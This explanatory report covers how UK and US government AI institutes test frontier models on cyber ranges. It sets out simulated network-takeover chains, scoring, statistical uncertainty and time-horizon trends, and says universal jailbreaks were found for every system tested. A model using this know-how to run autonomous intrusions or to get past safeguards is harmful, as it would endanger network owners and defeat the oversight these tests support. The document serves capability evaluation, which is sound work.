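# Government AI institutes testing frontier models on cyber ranges: what the tests measure and how independent they are

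## Who the state testers are and how a test run works

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an attacker can carry out a break-in from start to finish. Security teams use these networks to train people, and government institutes now also use them to test AI. The institutes give a model initial access to the network, some tools and an objective, then see how far it gets without human help. Most of the published government work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

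Their findings are influential. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that security experts widely cited the results AISI released six days later. Anyone relying on such results needs to know what the tests measure, and in particular whether a model that takes over a simulated company could do the same to a real one. They also need to know who controls the tests, since the institutes depend on AI companies for access to models and on governments for money and instructions.

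### Two institutes and their mandates

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of the report. In an October 2024 account of its work, AISI argued that state testers, unlike private ones, can use national-security information to design tests.

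In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a press release quoted in *The AI Security era has begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Transformer interpreted the change mainly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration, but also as a sensible narrowing to catastrophic risks. It also cited Politico's finding that the institute's website no longer gave "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models.

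The American body has had a less stable history. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after a directive from President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes its main job as largely unchanged: it tests models and acts as the industry's point of contact in government. But the new remit also directs the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, adds the task of comparing American AI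 systems with those of adversaries. One small office therefore measures both American and Chinese models while promoting American industry abroad. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is relevant whenever the centre ranks one country's models against another's.

The title of that page is the centre's newest name, adopted in the autumn of 2026. The name probably changed because the president ordered agencies that September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre's assessments from earlier in 2026 carry the name CAISI.

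CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing research. It also had no statute of its own, so it depended on decisions of the executive branch, which has renamed it twice. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the centre into law, which a House committee advanced in June.

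According to The Star, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. Such institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. As far as published work shows, the other members have done their cyber testing through joint exercises, and none has reported results from its own range. The main example is an exercise on testing AI agents that AISI wrote up in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about finding problems with the test methods than about the scores. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation.

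### A test run from access to transcript

A test run starts when a company voluntarily gives an institute access to a model, often before its public release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Mahmoud Ghanem (2025), who worked on AISI's cyber tests, explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institutes usually have only a short time to test a model and write up what they learn.

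Test results depend on which version of a model the testers receive. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, throughout development, and each can behave differently from the one customers use. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed one of the institute's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, tested later, completed it in 6 of 10.

The next step is to reduce or remove the model's safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A model on public sale is trained to refuse harmful requests, and its developer adds filters and account monitoring. CAISI said in its May announcement that developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* of 2026 describes "deliberately permissive conditions" in British testing too, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open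 internet.

A score from a test without safeguards describes what the model can do, which is more than an ordinary customer can get out of it, though the gap may be smaller than one would hope. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The answers its staff extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The effort required varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, an expert needed ten minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can easily remove the refusals and the developer cannot stop them. Testing without safeguards therefore gives a reasonable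 estimate of what a skilled and patient attacker could get from a model, but a poor estimate of what a casual user could.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, described a typical scaffold in their joint test of OpenAI's model o1. The scaffold sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. It turns the model's reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual machine and adds the output to the record. This process repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. In the o1 test, the attacking machine ran Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, and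 the model could also write programs, edit files and take compiled software apart to inspect it.

Testers put a lot of effort into the scaffold, because a poor one hides what a model can do. This work is called elicitation. AISI spent two weeks on it with one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate on such tasks with about 13% of the computing effort that an unoptimised one used. Every published score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. It is better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' abilities.

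The testers also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model may process and produce in one attempt. Larger budgets tend to raise scores, and the limits have grown greatly. In the American half of the o1 test, testers stopped each attempt after 100 messages, while AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges.

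Because model output is partly random, a single attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do, so AISI usually repeats each task ten times. Testers then report either Pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, or Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten tries. The two can differ widely. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a 10% chance per try becomes about 65%. Pass@10 is the right measure for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, while Pass@1 is more suitable for one whose first mistake would set off an alarm.

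Scoring is mostly automatic. On a range, the testers count how many steps of the attack the model completed. The count doesn't show why the model stopped where it did, so somebody has to read the transcript, the full record of commands and results. Ghanem described automatic graders that summarise where agents get stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. AISI has also released two transcript-reading tools, Inspect Scout and Transect. Security agencies have been part of the American process since at least the o1 test, in which specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts alongside the institute's own staff and gave their views on how realistic the tasks were.

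### From exam questions to captured flags

In 2023, many tests of AI models were lists of questions with an automatic grader. According to Ghanem, AISI's cyber team largely skipped that stage. Its experts probed models in conversation and moved quickly to capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions. A CTF is a self-contained exercise in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Grading requires no judgement because it only involves checking whether the string matches. Tasks from public competitions also allow comparison with humans, because the organisers recorded how long the best teams took. But players post solutions online, so a model's training data may include them. AISI therefore also commissioned private tasks, modelled on the misuse it was worried about.

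The o1 test of December 2024 shows what a government cyber assessment looked like at the time. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 competition tasks assembled by researchers at Stanford University, and ran each task ten times. o1 solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of the ten attempts (Pass@10), against 35% for the best of the other models. AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and graded them by the experience a human would need to solve them. At the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At apprentice level, meaning one to three years in the profession, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46%. The report gives o1's score at this level as 46% in its summary but 36% in its results chapter.

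So the two halves of one government report ranked the same two models in opposite order. AISI said its gap was within the margin of error, and each score in the American half had a standard error of about 8 points. With 40 or 47 tasks, small leads mean little. The difference between o1's results on a single attempt and over ten attempts is more reliable. On Cybench, its Pass@1 was about 35%. If it had a 35% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all 40 within ten attempts, but it solved 18. The model could do some tasks almost every time and others not at all, so more attempts of the same length would probably not have helped much.

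The institutes wrote that nobody should read the results as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release. AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's ability in the time it had. Only two of AISI's tasks were at expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks.

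Even a perfect CTF score would be weak evidence that a model could carry out a whole attack. Ghanem gives several reasons. Nearly all CTFs run on Linux servers, whereas company networks are full of Windows machines. The target is at most a handful of containers (lightweight simulated computers) on a flat network, where every machine can connect directly to every other and one quick scan finds them all. There are few false leads. Much of a real intrusion is slow, dull exploration, which competition designers leave out because players would hate it. Capturing the flag is pass-or-fail, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that never starts. Hardly any CTFs have realistic monitoring for the intruder to evade.

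AISI noted in its Mythos Preview evaluation that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. If a model got each step right 90% of the time and had no second chances, it would finish a chain of 32 steps about 3% of the time. In practice an agent can back up and try another way, so the result depends heavily on how well it notices and repairs its own mistakes. Short single-skill tasks barely test that ability.

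AISI uses ranges to address most of these complaints. They have several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and a long route to the goal, and testers can give credit for partial progress. Early scores were low. In one range with nine flags, the models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* increasingly captured the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two. The ranges skip the beginning of an attack by assuming initial access, a foothold inside or next to the target network, on the grounds that attackers have many ways to get one. The complaint about monitoring took much longer to address than the rest. In February 2025 Ghanem called the ability to avoid detection "probably the first thing" he would want to check. In April 2026 AISI was still reporting that its ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch the network and respond to an intruder,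 and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

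## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the first AISI ranges

Companies had been selling cyber ranges for years before AISI wanted one. In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem explained why hardly any of them suited tests of language models and why AISI turned to custom designs. The first two ranges for which AISI reported detailed results were The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

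### How AISI builds a range

Most commercial ranges train people to practise one technique or recognise one kind of attack, so they offer few possible actions and leave little doubt about what to try. An intruder in a company network has a great deal to look at, most of it irrelevant, and a promising weakness may lead nowhere. Some vendors built ranges for machines, but they designed them for the reinforcement-learning agents of the early 2020s, which learn by trial and error, or for automated tools that follow a fixed procedure. Ghanem thought these ranges skimp on realism where a language model is likely to get stuck. He guessed that nobody had built better ones because the people with the skills are busy defending real networks, which he considered probably a good thing.

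Ghanem's team next had to choose how to host the ranges. AISI's testing software, Inspect, mostly ran challenges in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so containers on a Linux server normally run only Linux software. The team considered keeping the containers and adding software to imitate firewalls between them, but decided against it because Windows machines and realistic security monitoring would still have been hard to add. Instead they ran virtual machines on dedicated physical servers. Each virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The team could then lay out the network however they liked and install old, unpatched commercial software in reasonable safety. AISI later published a plugin for Proxmox, a program that manages virtual machines, alongside its container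 tools. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends the Proxmox version for high-risk tests because it isolates the model more strongly.

Virtual machines also allow a range to be laid out like a company's network, which firewalls divide into segments, or subnets. An intruder who controls one machine can usually see only part of the rest. The model has to use that machine to reach the next segment, remember what it found earlier, and go back when a route fails. Ghanem wanted to see this kind of long reasoning, including whether a model would notice that a weakness found in one part of the network can also be exploited in another.

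Adding Windows brings in Active Directory, a Microsoft system many companies use to manage staff accounts and permissions. An intruder who controls it can often control most of the network. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, the announcement of a software package for building cyber tests, mentions ranges that simulate Active Directory, enterprise networks and critical national infrastructure.

False leads make it inefficient for a model to try everything it finds. That strategy can work in a hacking competition, where players can assume that anything suspicious is there for a reason. False leads also test whether the model can tell when to give up.

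Ghanem also wanted what he called a coherent exploitation story. His example was a suspicious-looking PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Such clues are very hard to create with software that generates ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a pool, because somebody has to plan both machines together. AISI therefore had each range designed as a whole, which is slow. In May 2026 the institute still had only two ranges, compared with dozens of narrow tasks, and that limits how far anyone can generalise from the results.

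AISI has publicly thanked the security company SpecterOps for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind its research on multi-step attacks. According to *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), a SpecterOps sales datasheet, the company bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' networks, which it calls its "greatest hits". If so, each step in an attack has probably worked in a real network. A range that combines these attacks is also likely to contain more openings than any one client's network did. The datasheet, dated April 2026, lists long attack chains among the things that current models struggle with, but Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones that same month.

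Every SpecterOps scenario has a known route to the goal, and AISI tells test builders in its guidance to verify that a task can be solved, because even a capable model would score zero on an impossible one. But a guaranteed route also helps the attacker, since a real intruder doesn't know whether a network has a way through and may give up even when there is one.

The ranges assume initial access, so they don't test whether a model can trick users into giving up their credentials, and Ghanem told a questioner that they don't simulate users inside the network either. His team had already cut back its studies of spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient) because it thought the danger was well documented and its effort would be more useful elsewhere. This is a reasonable division of labour, but a range score estimates only the chance of taking over a network once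 inside. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is that figure multiplied by the chance of getting in. A model that always took over a network but got in one time in twenty would succeed in 5% of its attacks.

### A corporate network and an industrial plant

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, gives the fullest official description of The Last Ones. The range has four subnets and about 20 hosts (individual machines), and the attack takes 32 steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists the stages. The attacker starts by mapping the network and breaking into a web application, then steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. Later it has to work out how compiled software works, exploit a command-and-control system (software that directs other machines remotely), and compromise the automated pipeline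 the company uses to build and release its programs. The attack ends when the attacker copies data out of the network.

The weaknesses along the way appear to be ordinary. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, includes results from private ranges run by an external tester. The card doesn't name the tester, but the results match AISI's. The model was the first to complete a corporate network simulation, and it failed at an industrial one. Anthropic listed outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials among the faults in those ranges. The difficulty comes from finding such faults on several machines and linking them.

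AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic's card gives "over 10 hours" for the corporate simulation, which is compatible with AISI's estimate but shows how imprecise such figures are. Even for its much shorter narrow tasks, AISI had timed people on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The 20-hour figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate, equivalent to a few days' work for a specialist.

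Cooling Tower is an attack on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Ghanem said the builders of such a range may need to emulate the controller hardware, so that testers can check whether the attacker has changed what the equipment does. The builders can't just hide a string of characters at the end of the range.

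### What a step is worth

Each step in The Last Ones is a checkpoint the attacker has to pass, in a largely fixed order. AISI also groups the steps into larger milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart with nine of them, from M1 (initial reconnaissance) to M9 (full network takeover). Milestones are easier to understand than step numbers for readers who haven't seen the range.

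Partial credit is a clear improvement on the all-or-nothing scoring of CTFs, but the steps are not equal units of work. According to TechInformed, the later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Twenty hours over 32 steps averages about 38 minutes each, but probably few steps take close to that. A model that reaches step 16 has finished half the steps but possibly much less than half the work, and gaining six steps near the start may represent less progress than gaining two near the end. Step counts also aren't comparable between ranges. Cooling Tower has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet models took longer to complete it.

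Because the order of the steps is fixed, a model that can't get past step 17 scores 16, even if it could have done every later step. The score therefore mostly measures where the model first got stuck, rather than how many of the 32 steps it can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a related example. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that the curve alone couldn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. A better scaffold might fix the second problem without helping with the first.

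Averaging over attempts also loses information. The average number of steps is the sum, over all 32 steps, of the share of attempts that completed each one, so very different results can produce the same average. A model that always stops after step 16 averages 16, and so does one that completes all 32 steps in half its attempts and none in the rest. A defender should worry far more about the second model. Reporting how many attempts completed each step would distinguish the two and take up little more space than the average.

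### The results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5

AISI published its first Mythos Preview results in April 2026. The model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, released that February, came second, averaging 16 steps and never completing the attack.

Most of Mythos Preview's six-step average lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it completed the attack. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three completed attacks account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the seven failures, or just under 18 each. That is only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's average, although the comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview because it sets its worse attempts against all of Opus 4.6's. As far as one can tell from these figures, a typical attempt did not end near step 22.

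The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an industrial range. Anthropic's system card treats this failure as a limit on how much the model had improved, which is fair if the question is whether it could complete the attack. But the failure doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, and AISI warned against drawing that conclusion. The model got stuck in the range's IT sections, the ordinary computer systems that an attacker has to cross before reaching the controllers, so its score gives almost no information about how it would have done in the industrial part.

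AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In the same round of reporting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

### How much ten attempts can establish

Anyone who tosses a fair coin ten times will get three heads or fewer about one time in six. A score of 3 out of 10 is therefore compatible with a wide range of true success rates. One standard way to work out that range is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising, and for a 95% interval its limits are

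(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
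| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap heavily, and the doubling from 3 to 6 completed attacks is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better at this range. If chance alone had divided the nine completed attacks in 20 attempts between the checkpoints, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result points the same way, which makes an improvement more plausible. The same calculation applies to GPT-5.5 and the later checkpoint, which also scored 3 and 6, so these results don't establish a ranking between them.

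Even the difference between the first checkpoint's 3 of 10 and Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Pooling the older models gives much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance. AISI had given six of them a combined 40 attempts with the full token budget, and none had completed the attack. Comparing 3 of 10 with 0 of 40 gives a *p*-value of about 0.006. Pooling is crude because some of the models were clearly weaker than others, but luck is a poor explanation for the April result.

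The average step counts add information because they include the failed attempts, and 22 against 16 is a sizeable gap, but they are less precise than one might expect. Three attempts at 32 steps and seven averaging about 18 imply a standard deviation of about 7 steps or more, so the average of 22 has a standard error of at least 2 steps. AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest attempt for each model, which isn't enough to calculate a proper confidence interval for the difference. Some of the older models' averages also come from only five attempts at the largest budgets.

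Testers would need roughly 42 attempts per checkpoint to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI put the cost of a full-budget attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 42 attempts would cost around $3,600. Mythos Preview was expected to cost several times as much, but a government institute could still afford it. The short testing period before a release probably limits the number of attempts more than cost does. AISI acknowledged in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of its narrow tasks, that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

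The other source of uncertainty is that each range is a single network, and more attempts wouldn't remove it. The Wilson interval covers only chance variation between runs of the same model on the same range, not how the model would do on a different company's network with different weaknesses. For this reason, AISI treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its narrow tasks.

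This uncertainty is a serious problem for ranking two models or judging how fast one is improving. It matters less for whether Mythos Preview can carry out this kind of attack at all, because one complete success shows that it can. Even an 11% success rate, the bottom of the interval, would be enough for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again.

### AISI's own conclusion

AISI drew a fairly narrow conclusion from the result on The Last Ones. It said Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. "At least" is justified because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. The other qualifications reflect the design of the range, which was small, had known weaknesses and no active defenders, and started the model inside the network. AISI added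 that it couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The evidence supports that conclusion and would also support a slightly stronger one about skill, since the model kept track of a long attack across several segments and recovered from its mistakes often enough to finish. Until then there was reason to doubt that any model could do this, even one that did well on CTFs. The evidence doesn't show how often the model would succeed against small companies in general, and AISI didn't offer an estimate.

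AISI also recognised that the range would soon be too easy, writing in April that environments without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the hardest of these has stronger security controls and no planted attack route.

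## Trend estimates and the effect of computing budgets

Mythos Preview's ten attempts at each of two ranges were enough to show that it had done something new, but they can't show how fast models in general are improving. To estimate that rate, AISI uses its narrow task suite, a set of short single-skill exercises that contained 96 tasks by July 2026. AISI converts each model's scores into a single number, the time horizon, and estimates how many months that number takes to double.

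### How AISI calculates a time horizon

AISI assigns each task an estimate of how long a human expert would need for it. Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so testers can fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human completion time. AISI's more recent work uses a logistic curve, which can take the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *P*(*t*) equals 0.8, which works out at *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so two published figures for the same model can differ several-fold just because the testers chose different thresholds.

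AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, for example, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each task. The model should therefore solve about four in five hacking tasks that would take an expert that long, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes measure the tasks' difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended. The measure is imperfect because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard.

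### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged (models that work through a problem at length before answering).

With a doubling time of *d* months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The older estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the newer one 5.9-fold. In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

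Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models date from April 2026, so their results can't settle that question, because estimating a rate requires results spread over time.

Other groups' figures are similar. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study of hacking tasks by the firm Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

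| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR data, software, since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent. They all rate difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and they use overlapping sets of models, so a flaw in the method would probably affect them all.

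### How firm the estimates are

AISI fits its trend only to the most capable models at each date, which leaves few data points, and the November estimate had even fewer than February's. Some of the apparent acceleration between the two may therefore be noise. No single model is responsible for the February result. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year.

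This check can't detect errors in the tasks themselves, because those errors affect every model. Most of the human completion times are estimates. If they were all too long by the same proportion, every horizon would be too long as well, but the doubling time would still be right. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. If the times were right for 15-minute tasks but twice too long for eight-hour ones, a measured rise in the horizon from 15 minutes to eight hours would really be a rise to four hours. That is four doublings instead of five, so a measured doubling time of 4.7 months should have been 5.9. AISI also has the least data on long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for them.

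The best models now pass nearly all of the tasks. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops below 80%. If the model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate that point. As of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. For a model that passes everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. Two models with perfect scores may therefore differ greatly in ability, and the results won't show further progress.

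Six tasks are too few to establish a firm minimum. A model that could solve only 80% of all cyber tasks of this length would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving six picked at random. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record on six tasks is compatible with a model that can solve as few as 61% of such tasks. AISI needs many more tasks of this length, as well as longer ones. Both are slow to produce, because timing a human expert on a single task takes at least a full working day.

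METR has run into the same problem with software tasks. Its rule for fitting trends leaves out any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows this rule in its projections. The rule keeps unreliable values out of the fit, but it also prevents the trend line from reflecting an acceleration among the strongest models.

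### Why the cap is 2.5 million tokens

AISI deliberately sets a low computing budget when it estimates time horizons. A fixed cap makes results comparable between models tested at different dates. In May, success rates without the cap were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI acknowledged that the cap and its simple agent scaffold both lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

The cap of 2.5 million tokens also means that the horizon reflects token efficiency as well as skill. A model that needs 3 million tokens to solve a task fails, even if it would succeed every time with that many. A model can therefore raise its score by wasting fewer tokens.

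The ranges' limit of 100 million tokens is 40 times the limit in the time-horizon tests. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the first two ranges, compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and reports that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. A range score is therefore closer to a model's upper limit than a time horizon is, but it may still be below that limit.

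### What happens when the budget rises

AISI has published two studies of this effect, the first in March 2026 with the security company Irregular. Each organization ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its private cyber tasks, with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of model output and tool results. Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used a compaction tool that let them keep track of more of their earlier work, and Irregular did something similar.

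AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers had previously assumed that extra budget would change little, because older models tended to lose track or get stuck early.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. At the same rate, the next 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern must end by the time success reaches 100%, but it explains why finding a model's upper limit gets expensive.

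A single attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. Irregular suggested measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker would presumably choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, while a tester who wants to find the limit of a model's abilities has to spend more.

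The second study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, followed in the summer of 2026 and also covered software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods. The cyber part used 71 narrow tasks, ten models and five attempts per task, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding, so one long attempt also gives a result for every smaller budget.

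All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, but the standard for improvement was low. The researchers counted a curve as rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to meet that standard. The finding therefore doesn't show that much larger budgets would bring large gains.

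On The Last Ones, by contrast, two of the five models leveled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 stopped at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview stopped at a high one. By the same standard, one extra step in one attempt would have counted as continued growth, so neither model can have gained anything in the second half of its budget. The earlier finding of no plateau evidently doesn't hold for every model.

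Larger budgets do not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing effort helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking tasks are well suited to such checks because an attempted break-in usually either works or fails.

AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. It compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, using the successful attempt at each that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose in proportion to human completion time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these determine a strong model's horizon. No model had completed The Last Ones with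 a budget below 30 million tokens.

### A score without its budget

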